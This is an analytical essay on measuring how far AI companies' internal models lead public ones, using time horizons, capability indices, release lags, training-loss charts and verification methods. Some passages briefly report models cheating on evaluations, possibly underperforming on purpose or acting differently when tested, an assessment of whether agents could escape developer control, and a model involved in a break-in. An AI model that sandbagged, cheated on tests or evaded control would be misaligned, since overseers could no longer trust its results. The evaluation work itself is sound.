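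Measuring the gap in time requires an agreed start date. The earliest option is the first successful test of a half-trained model. The start of internal deployment is later but more relevant to power, since people can hardly exploit a model before they can use it. But a company could keep postponing the official start while its staff quietly relied on the model, so the indicator should record both dates.

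The open-weight lag adds to the lag between internal and public models. Suppose public closed models are three months behind internal ones, and open-weight models are eight months behind the public closed ones. Somebody who depends on open-weight models is then 11 months behind the insiders. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that is a ratio of about 8.

### Time horizon, composite index or perplexity

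Time horizon has the most intuitive unit of the available scales. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from its length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Success rates still vary among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

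The scale is less reliable at the top, where the internal models are. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. If a test has too few difficult tasks, the internal model reaches the maximum score first, and the public model may then appear to catch up. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the limited set of about 230 tasks often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. That uncertainty is larger than the whole gap in the two-company example.

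A ratio of two horizons can be more reliable than the horizons themselves, though. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that one kind of systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such an error changes both horizons by the same factor, it cancels in the ratio. The doubling time, which is used to convert the ratio to months, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

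Equal ratios between time horizons may still not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task time, so ratios between today's much longer horizons should be easier to compare.

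Both models also have to take the same test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so someone who compared a company's figure for real internal use with a benchmark figure for a public model could mistakenly conclude that the public was far ahead.

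The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to scores on 59 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, science questions and METR's time horizons, to place 264 AI models on one scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores about 120 and GPT-5 about 150. Before fitting, Epoch rescales the benchmarks so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions. It uses each AI model's best score across settings such as thinking effort, which suits a comparison of the best performance available to insiders and to the public.

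A model needs only four benchmark scores to be included in the index, which would help with internal models because companies rarely run identical sets of tests. But ECI points are not intuitive, so readers will usually want them converted into time. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) did this for METR's chart of Anthropic models, which uses a similar composite score. Two gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points each equalled about three weeks of progress at a trend of 29 points a year. A composite is also the scale most likely to hide a lead in one dangerous ability.

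Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. More exactly, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct next piece of text. A developer can calculate it cheaply at any point in training, without setting tasks or paying people to attempt them. Unlike a benchmark, it has no set of questions that can become too easy for models.

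Perplexity has two large drawbacks as a measure of the gap. Comparing two models is fair only if both predict the same text, neither saw that text in training, and the calculation allows for differences in how they divide text into pieces. And developers normally measure perplexity before the later training that teaches a model to reason through problems and use tools, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly at hacking. I would use perplexity as a supporting measure, for instance to check whether a company's underlying models are improving faster than its published test scores suggest. For the gap itself, I would rely on time horizon by domain, with the ECI as a check.

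### How long a gap should last before it counts

There is no agreed rule for how long a gap must last before it becomes a warning. Some delay is normal, such as the six weeks or more that Claude Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic. A one-month threshold would set off warnings almost constantly, and people would start to ignore them.

A threshold fixed in months also becomes laxer as AI progress speeds up. A six-month gap meant a ratio of internal to public ability of about 1.8 when ability doubled every 7 months, but it means about 3.2 when ability doubles every 3.6 months. To keep the permitted ratio at 2, the threshold would have to shrink from 7 months to 3.6. It would make more sense to set one threshold for the size of the gap, measured in doublings, and another for how long the gap must persist.

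The indicator should measure how long the gap has lasted rather than how long any one model has stayed internal. If a company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one three months later, the public is always one model behind. An indicator that recorded only each model's delay would show a series of three-month delays, even if insiders had held a lead continuously for years.

Monthly readings would be better than quarterly ones. If an indicator came out every quarter and a warning required two high readings in a row, the warning could come up to six months after the gap opened. At the present pace, the best models would improve about threefold in that time. Monthly readings look feasible, if demanding, since METR says a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

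An indicator could have one trigger for a moderate gap that persists and another for a very wide one. It might issue a warning when the field's ratio in hacking or AI research stays above 2 for three months, or as soon as a confirmed reading goes above 4, which is about seven months of progress at the current rate. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has tested them against real events. The second trigger has no waiting period because a group that could do serious damage with a large lead might not need to hold it for long.

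## How large has the gap been so far?

Over the past two years, the best public models have probably trailed the best internal ones by one to four months. This estimate is rough because outsiders have no dated series of tests on internal models. The best evidence comes from early 2026, when outside testers had access to several companies' internal models at once. Release dates also help, since companies sometimes announce a model well before the public can use it. The training measurements and mathematical proofs that companies published in late 2026 are more striking but much harder to turn into an estimate of the gap.

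### What outside testers saw

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR came close to a like-for-like test of internal and public models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning the models write out while working on a problem, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast progress was going. METR tested public models too. The assessment used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

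Most of METR's evaluations of individual models are tied to the models' release. METR lists 15 such evaluations since March 2023, and those for o3 and GPT-5 are dated the day those models came out. The 2026 exercise instead looked at whatever each company was using internally, whether or not a release was coming.

METR designed the exercise to assess whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, and the executive summary of its report gives no figure for the gap. According to a second-hand summary of the full report, METR compared the models directly and found that none of the internal models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May 2026. That finding deserves some caution because the executive summary doesn't include it.

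Even if the comparison is accurate, it would not show that the gap was small in March, because it sets models that METR tested by 16 March against the public record two months later, when the public had had time to catch up. A model can also be documented before the public can use it. Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April, so it was probably in use during METR's test period. The general public still couldn't use it on 19 May, but a comparison with documented models could have counted it on the public side.

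The terms of the exercise limit what it can show about the whole field. A company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, and could redact or anonymise its private information. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' capabilities, but finding the best internal model in the field requires such comparisons. The four named participants don't include xAI or any Chinese developer.

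Differences between the strongest models may also have gone undetected because METR had too few difficult tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, apparently written early in 2026, puts the longest known time horizon at 12 hours and says this was close to the most METR could measure.

METR's second exercise ran from August to October 2026. Its published assessment covers only Anthropic and mainly estimates how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about eleven weeks of work at the company, including about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress had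 roughly doubled in speed, though Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

If Anthropic's release delays stayed the same, the faster pace would have nearly doubled the gap between its internal and public models on the index. METR's figures can't show whether the delays changed, and the acceleration may be smaller than it looks. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress.

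According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial concern, but it prevents the people best placed to judge the gap from publishing much of what they know.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's account of the models the company had on 15 July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This shows roughly how capable Anthropic's models were that summer in one of the abilities that matter most, but not whether the public had anything similar.

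### How long announced models took to reach the public

When a company announces a model before releasing it, anyone can count the days between the announcement and the release. The table gives five cases. The general release column shows when ordinary customers could use the model or something about as good.

| Model | First announced or shown | General release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 12 September 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 12 weeks |
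| OpenAI o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 17 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | July 2025 | 27 November 2025 (DeepSeek's equivalent) | About 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | About 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | Early September 2026 | About 1 month |

The o1 case is the weakest, because customers could use a preview version from the first day and lacked only the finished model. The end date for the mathematics model is when a competitor matched its ability, because it isn't clear when OpenAI itself released something as good.

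All five lags probably start too late, because a company has to have a working model before it can announce one. Adding the six weeks of earlier internal use brings Mythos Preview's lag to more than three months. The same correction would lengthen the other lags by amounts outsiders don't know.

Competitors can end a lag early, though, by releasing a similar model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, about two weeks before o3 came out. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 and o3 a score of 147.1, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. If o3 was about as good in December 2024 as at its release, the public had something close to it from a different company after 14 or 15 weeks. Public models kept improving in small steps over the following year. Epoch's list has seven new public records between o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about one every six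 and a half weeks. At that pace, an internal model that stopped improving would soon lose its lead.

The lags in the table were shorter in 2026 than in 2025, but time horizons grew faster. At METR's older estimate of a doubling in time horizon every 7 months, o3's 17-week lag gave insiders about 1.5 times the public's time horizon. At the 2026 pace of a doubling every 3.6 months, Mythos Preview's two-month lag gave them about the same advantage, though it was only half as long. Astra's one-month lag gave them about 1.2 times the public's time horizon.

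These figures assume that every model was on the general trend, but Mythos Preview was well above it in at least one dangerous ability. In June 2026 an Epoch AI review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. According to the review, it was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. The selected organisations that had the model in April therefore had an advantage in exploiting flaws equal to several months of progress, but only for about two months, until Fable 5 came out.

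Fable 5 also closed less of the gap in hacking than its release date suggests. It belongs to the same class of model, but Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Customers who wanted an exploit might therefore still have been behind insiders in June, even though those who wanted help with an ordinary program would have caught up.

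The larger problem with the table is that it includes only models that eventually had a public equivalent. Models that companies never release, or haven't released yet, have no end date. One is the OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in and was later deactivated by OpenAI. There may be many more. According to Delaney and Acharya, a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Many were presumably variants or failed experiments, but the leak suggests that outsiders usually see little of a company's work. The average gap in the table is therefore probably smaller than the average for all internal models.

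### What companies' training records add

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a direct look at an unreleased model when its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Pachocki wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

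The record covers 13 models, tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. It gives each model's log-perplexity (the natural logarithm of its perplexity), where lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the model at 0.76 about 47%.

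Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the last point on the chart is an internal model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and "a further gap to the next internal model". So within days of releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI already had a model that predicted code better. This is good evidence that a gap existed in late November, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it.

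The size of that gap in months depends on how fast loss is falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A difference of 0.013 between a public and an internal model would be about one month's progress at the new rate, or seven months' at the old one. The fit excludes the internal model, so that model did not affect the steeper line.

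That line may be unreliable for several reasons. OpenAI admits that the set of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A change in how the models divide text into pieces might also have affected the older scores.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) accepts the sudden fall but suggests that OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would be a one-time recovery, so the gap wouldn't keep growing at the new rate. This explanation fits the timing of the change quite well, and a few more models should show whether it is right.

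The chart also doesn't show how long OpenAI had each model before the public did, because it plots released models at their release dates. GPT-6.2 appears in November 2026, but its pretraining must have finished earlier. OpenAI could show this lag by adding the date each training run ended, which would be easy and would reveal less to competitors than the loss figures already do.

Loss is a poor guide to how much more one model can do than another. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If o3 had been internal while GPT-4o was public, comparing their losses would have shown no gap. Loss can also suggest a gap that doesn't exist. A new internal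 model might predict code better than GPT-6.2 but be worse at real work because OpenAI hadn't finished training it.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It also shows loss falling over time, and the paper makes the same point about reinforcement learning. But the two companies' curves can't be combined to find the best model in the field, because the companies use different training data and divide up text differently. Each curve can only be used to compare a company's models with its own earlier ones, so at most it shows that company's gap.

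### What the autumn's mathematics can bear

In autumn 2026, unreleased models produced results that would have seemed implausible two years earlier. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that the company withdrew three because of a sign error. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with an unreleased Claude model, and the mathematicians who maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day.

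The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and withdrawing three of the 722 manuscripts does little to weaken OpenAI's results. The proof and these results show that internal models were extremely good at mathematics that autumn, but the size of the gap also depends on what public models could have done on the same problems with the same effort.

OpenAI's manuscripts come closest to allowing a fair comparison, because the company used a mostly uniform method. According to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), it gave its internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Someone could give the same problems to GPT-6 Astra, which had been public since September, with the same prompts and computing budget. The gap would be small if Astra made progress on 300 problems, and large if it made progress on only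 30.

Astra would plausibly do fairly well. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. With a public score that high, FrontierMath can no longer measure how much stronger an internal model is. Unsolved problems are among the few mathematical tests still hard enough to distinguish internal models from public ones, but each can be used only once because its solution then becomes public.

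A fair comparison is harder for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the model's approach until near the end, so the result reflects an expert's judgement as well as the model's ability. The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which suggests that producing it took a great deal of computing. Few members of the public could have given a public model that much expert guidance and computing. Part of the gap between insiders and outsiders therefore came from differences in expertise and computing, and releasing the model would not have closed that part.

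Successes are also more likely to be reported than failures. Companies have good reason to announce an unreleased model's proofs, while a mathematician who spends a week failing to get a proof from a public model usually tells nobody. Outsiders also don't know how many famous problems the internal models failed to solve.

The lag in mathematics may have been short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, six weeks after the manuscripts. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's loss chart that one of the company's major mathematical results came from either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If the manuscripts also came from one of these, then by mid-November the public was using the October model or one with the same pretraining. But the internal version might have had different later training or much more computing power, and either could matter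 more for mathematics than the shared pretraining.

The autumn's results are better evidence about how the leading companies compare. In October both Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a standard logic problem. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later. Neither company seems to have been far ahead in this kind of work.

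### Did the gap widen during 2026?

The gap in months probably didn't widen among models that companies released. The announced lags were about four months for o3 and the mathematics model in 2025, then two months for Mythos Preview and one for Astra. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, and the starting dates depend on when companies chose to announce. Still, these cases are not evidence that companies had begun to hold all their best models back for longer.

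The size of the gap in ability depends on the domain. The gap in general ability has not clearly grown, because shorter delays before release have roughly offset faster progress. The gap in exploiting software flaws almost certainly widened in the spring, when Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend and only selected organisations could use it. The pattern repeated in September, when OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

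The gap at the end of 2026 is the hardest to judge. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If public models were one to two months behind, the best internal model would have had a horizon of about 33 to 40 hours. This estimate extrapolates from earlier lags, so it would be too low if an internal model had already pulled much further ahead.

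If people using public models can get results comparable to those in OpenAI's October manuscripts from a similar set of problems by mid-February 2027, the lag for the model behind the manuscripts will be no longer than the lags in 2025. If they can't, the lag will be the longest in the table, at a time when four months of progress matters more than ever.

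## What makes the gap hard to measure?

Even an evaluator who could test every model inside every AI company would have to make choices that affect the measured size of the gap. METR had close to this level of access at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but Bot Mutiny reported that METR's estimate of how much faster the company's scores were rising ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted could also plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

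### Which internal model to test

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, each slightly different from the last. Staff may adapt one checkpoint for coding and another for research, then keep training both. Kwon and Casper note that because these changes can be continuous, there may be no natural moment to assess an internal system. Staff may move to a newer checkpoint before an evaluation is finished.

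Whether a gap exists can depend on how checkpoints are counted. In METR's chart of Anthropic's models, two unnamed internal models have the same dates as public ones. dprkay, who redrew the chart, infers that each pair consists of two checkpoints of the same pretrained model. Their scores differ by about three weeks' progress. That difference counts as a gap if each checkpoint is treated as a separate model, but not if all checkpoints from one pretraining run are treated as one model.

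A workable rule would be to test the best checkpoint that any person or system in the company could use that day. This excludes a promising half-trained checkpoint that nobody can use yet, but includes an "experimental" one that hundreds of employees rely on. The evaluator also has to identify the best checkpoint. In METR's exercise in early 2026, the four companies themselves confirmed that they had shared their best models, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator with full access could check this by seeing which models staff choose for their hardest work.

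Specialised models also make the gap hard to measure, because a low average can hide a high score in one domain. Suppose a public model scores 70 in each of five domains, and a company has an internal model that scores 95 in hacking and 50 in the other four. The internal model's average is 59, so an indicator that used only the internal model with the highest average would leave it out. Comparing the best internal score in each domain with the best public score, whichever models achieved them, would fix this.

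A company with dozens of internal models will have some that score well by luck. If 50 equally good models take a test with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 4.5 points too high. The evaluator should therefore retest the top scorer on new tasks before reporting a lead over public models.

### How budgets create a gap or hide it

Elicitation takes several steps, and each can favour either the internal or the public model. METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its work. Evaluators try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix any faults that have nothing to do with ability. They then run the main test with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Afterwards they check whether the text limit was high enough and whether the model cheated. Employees who have used an internal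 model for months may get more out of it than an evaluator can in a week. But a public model has had millions of users looking for better ways to prompt it.

The computing budget can matter even more. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and each attempt costs $20. A public model always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves another 30, and has a 10% chance per attempt on each of the other 40. A customer who can afford one attempt per task will solve 34 on average, the 30 easy ones plus a tenth of the 40.

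The laboratory that built the model can spend up to $600 per task, enough for 30 attempts, and has a program that recognises a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The laboratory therefore solves about 38 of the 40 uncertain tasks and scores 68 in total, twice the customer's score with the same model.

Suppose the lab also has an internal model that is identical to the public one, except that it has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt at those 40 tasks.

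| Model | Score with one attempt per task | Score with up to 30 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 34 | 68 |
| Internal model | 50 | 70 |

The internal model leads by 16 points when both models get one attempt, but by only 2 when both get thirty. If the laboratory compared its own result at thirty attempts with a typical customer's result at one, it would report a gap of 36 points. If it gave the internal model one attempt while outside enthusiasts gave the public model thirty, the internal model would appear to be 18 points behind.

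An indicator should therefore report scores at two or more fixed budgets. Fixing the amount of computing would be fairer than fixing the number of dollars, because a company can run its own models at cost and an internal model has no list price.

Extra attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as it often can in hacking and AI research. There is no equally reliable way to pick the best of 30 election strategies, so a bigger budget for attempts is likely to help insiders less in politics.

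A gap in access can also exist when everyone has the same model. If the laboratory in the example released its internal model, it would still score 70, while a customer with one attempt per task would score 50. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference in computing power at "like 10,000x", though he doesn't explain this figure in the quoted post.

A chart OpenAI published of its researchers' model use gives some evidence of heavy spending. By dprkay's reading, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth a day in mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At that rate, a year of working days would cost nearly $2 million. Outsiders could buy a similar amount, but very few have the money. OpenAI may also pay much less than outsiders would, since dprkay assumes that the figure uses list prices and that the company's real cost is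 about a tenth of that.

An indicator should therefore also record what insiders and ordinary customers can achieve with the same model at the budgets each typically has.

### When the tests stop working

By March 2026, METR had so few difficult tasks that its estimates were very imprecise. It also had to guess more often how long people would take on the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months. Testing two models on the same tasks cancels some of this uncertainty, but a gap of two or three months could easily still be too small to detect.

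The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

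Harder tasks help measure the gap only if some models can do them. If neither the best public model nor the best internal model produces a useful test design, they get the same score, even if the internal model's designs were nearly good enough. Open-ended tasks also need human graders, who are slower than a program and may disagree with each other.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Having three professionals attempt one 100-hour task would cost $30,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, and a useful test needs many such tasks. The test would also need replacing fairly soon, since Sarma and colleagues say leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. They suggest adding new questions every month or generating them during testing, which also makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

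Models may also score below their real ability on a test, either because they recognise it as a test and behave differently or because somebody has trained them to hold back. If only the internal model did this, the gap would look smaller than it is. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist about the test conditions, which made METR more confident in the results.

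Both checks rely on the developer to hand over the reasoning and answer truthfully. The review also works only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. An evaluator with full access could compare the test results with the model's daily work. Naam found that models normally do much better on benchmarks than on real work inside companies, so it would be suspicious if a model did better at work than on the test.

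### Lowering the figure without narrowing the gap

If regulators or journalists paid attention to the indicator, companies would have a reason to make the gap look small. The simplest way would be to use a model for months before declaring it finished, so that the official calendar lag covered only the few weeks between completion and release. Evaluators could counter this by checking internal logs for when a checkpoint began writing production code or running experiments, whatever the company called it. They could also choose test dates at short notice, so that a company couldn't time its releases to make the gap small on the day of the test.

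A company could also split an ability across systems. One model might find flaws in software, another might write the exploits and a third might move through the target's network. Each would fail a test that required a complete attack, but together they might pass. Kwon and Casper describe internal set-ups in which AI systems call on one another, which makes it hard to say where one system ends. Evaluators could counter this by testing what an employee can get done. They would receive a senior researcher's tools and permissions and could use any combination of internal systems.

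Choosing favourable benchmarks would be harder to prove, because every company has to choose some. A benchmark that public models have nearly mastered will show almost no gap, however good the internal model is. A company could also make the gap look smaller by changing how it scores the models. ErnestScribbler found that taking account of failed human attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28 to 47%. At the current pace, a company that made this adjustment only for the public model would shorten the apparent lag by 1.3 to 2 months. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the scoring rules in advance and keeping the questions private.

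Finally, a company could release its best model at a price few people can pay, or with a limit of a few questions a day. The model would count as public, and the measured capability gap would fall to zero. Scoring models at fixed budgets would reveal this, because the model would add nothing to what a person could achieve with an ordinary customer's budget. A high price doesn't prove bad intent, since some models are expensive to run, but the indicator needs this correction whatever the reason for the price.

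These countermeasures work only if the evaluator is testing the right model. A company could hand over a weaker one, or an older checkpoint with the same name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The evaluator could confirm that the weights and code in the test matched those in daily use, without either side seeing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-funded government trying to cheat, though a company would probably find cheating harder.

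Evaluators also depend on companies for continued access. In its early-2026 exercise, METR was fairly reluctant to contest redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its conclusions. It said it did this because it needed good working relationships with the companies. Evaluators using voluntary access to produce an indicator would face the same pressure every month.

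### What outsiders could find out

Without access to internal models, outsiders depend mostly on what companies publish. Ordinary test results can usually confirm a gap only after the internal model is released and people work out how long it must have existed. Even the record of public models is incomplete. The May 2026 version of METR's time horizon page had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A proof or an exploit that no public model could produce can reveal a large gap immediately, but the company chooses when to announce it.

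Published summaries can also be vaguer than the evidence behind them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could reasonably have imagined a much lower number.

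Statements by AI company staff can give earlier warning. Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings at Anthropic shouldn't have surprised outsiders, because they matched what people at Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying in public. He notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is a good reason to take insiders seriously, even though they have an interest in impressing investors.

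Staff statements can alert outsiders to a large gap, but it is much harder to get a reliable measurement from them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report and concluded that the results gave little information about the overall level of risk. The sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions were all problems, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

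Leaks could also reveal a gap early, but nobody can rely on them. A list of model names, like the one that exposed xAI's internal models, shows that the models exist but reveals almost nothing about what they can do. A leaked log of test scores would be much more useful. Leaked weights would let outsiders test the model, but they would also let other people use it, which could be more dangerous than the gap.

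Whistleblowers probably offer the best chance of detecting a large gap while it still matters. They can explain what a model does, who may use it and whether the company's public account is true. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, partly because they have worked well elsewhere. These methods can also verify many kinds of claim, from how a model was trained to how many chips a factory made. Inspectors could interview employees separately and compare their answers. Like leaks, though, whistleblowing and interviews work less well when only a few people know about the model.

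Estimates of computing power are more useful for working out where a secret project could be than what it has achieved. Secret data centres may be hard to spot, and developers can spread training across many sites, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips through their supply chain instead, which only a few companies control. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none were removed. New chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. But somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies.

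Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check what chips are doing. A data centre records its work, and inspectors check the records, for example by rerunning some of the jobs. They aim to show that too few chip-hours remain for a secret training run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 90% of a month's work. The remaining 10% is equivalent to 10,000 chips running all month. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so even this much checking would leave room for one.

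The accounting would also need constant updating. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a run that needs 90,000 chips today will need only 10,000 in two years. Some proposed controls wouldn't restrict internal use. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can run a finished model but can't take part in a large training run. This could prevent a company from secretly training a successor, but the company could still use a model it had already trained and kept from the public.

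Intelligence agencies could find a large gap early by recruiting employees, intercepting messages or stealing test records. They have a better chance of learning a hidden model's actual scores than any other outsiders without authorized access. But if a government published its findings, nobody else could easily check them. Most of the technical alternatives that Scher and Thiergart describe would take years to develop, though they think physical inspections could often be used instead if governments were willing to allow them.

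Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, which makes sense because the signals fail in different ways. If a company doubled its chips while its customer traffic stayed flat and its releases slowed, it would be using a lot of computing power for something outsiders couldn't see. This wouldn't prove that it had a much better model, but a regulator or journalist would know to talk to its employees.

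## Is a wide gap a sign of a power grab or of caution?

A wide gap could be a sign of either. A company that fears what criminals would do with its model will keep it from the public, and so will a company that wants the model's power for itself. Claude Mythos Preview is the hardest case so far. Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and there is decent evidence that this was sensible. But the restriction also let Anthropic, a private company, decide who could use a strategically important ability. Anthropic could have acted out of caution and still ended up with that power.

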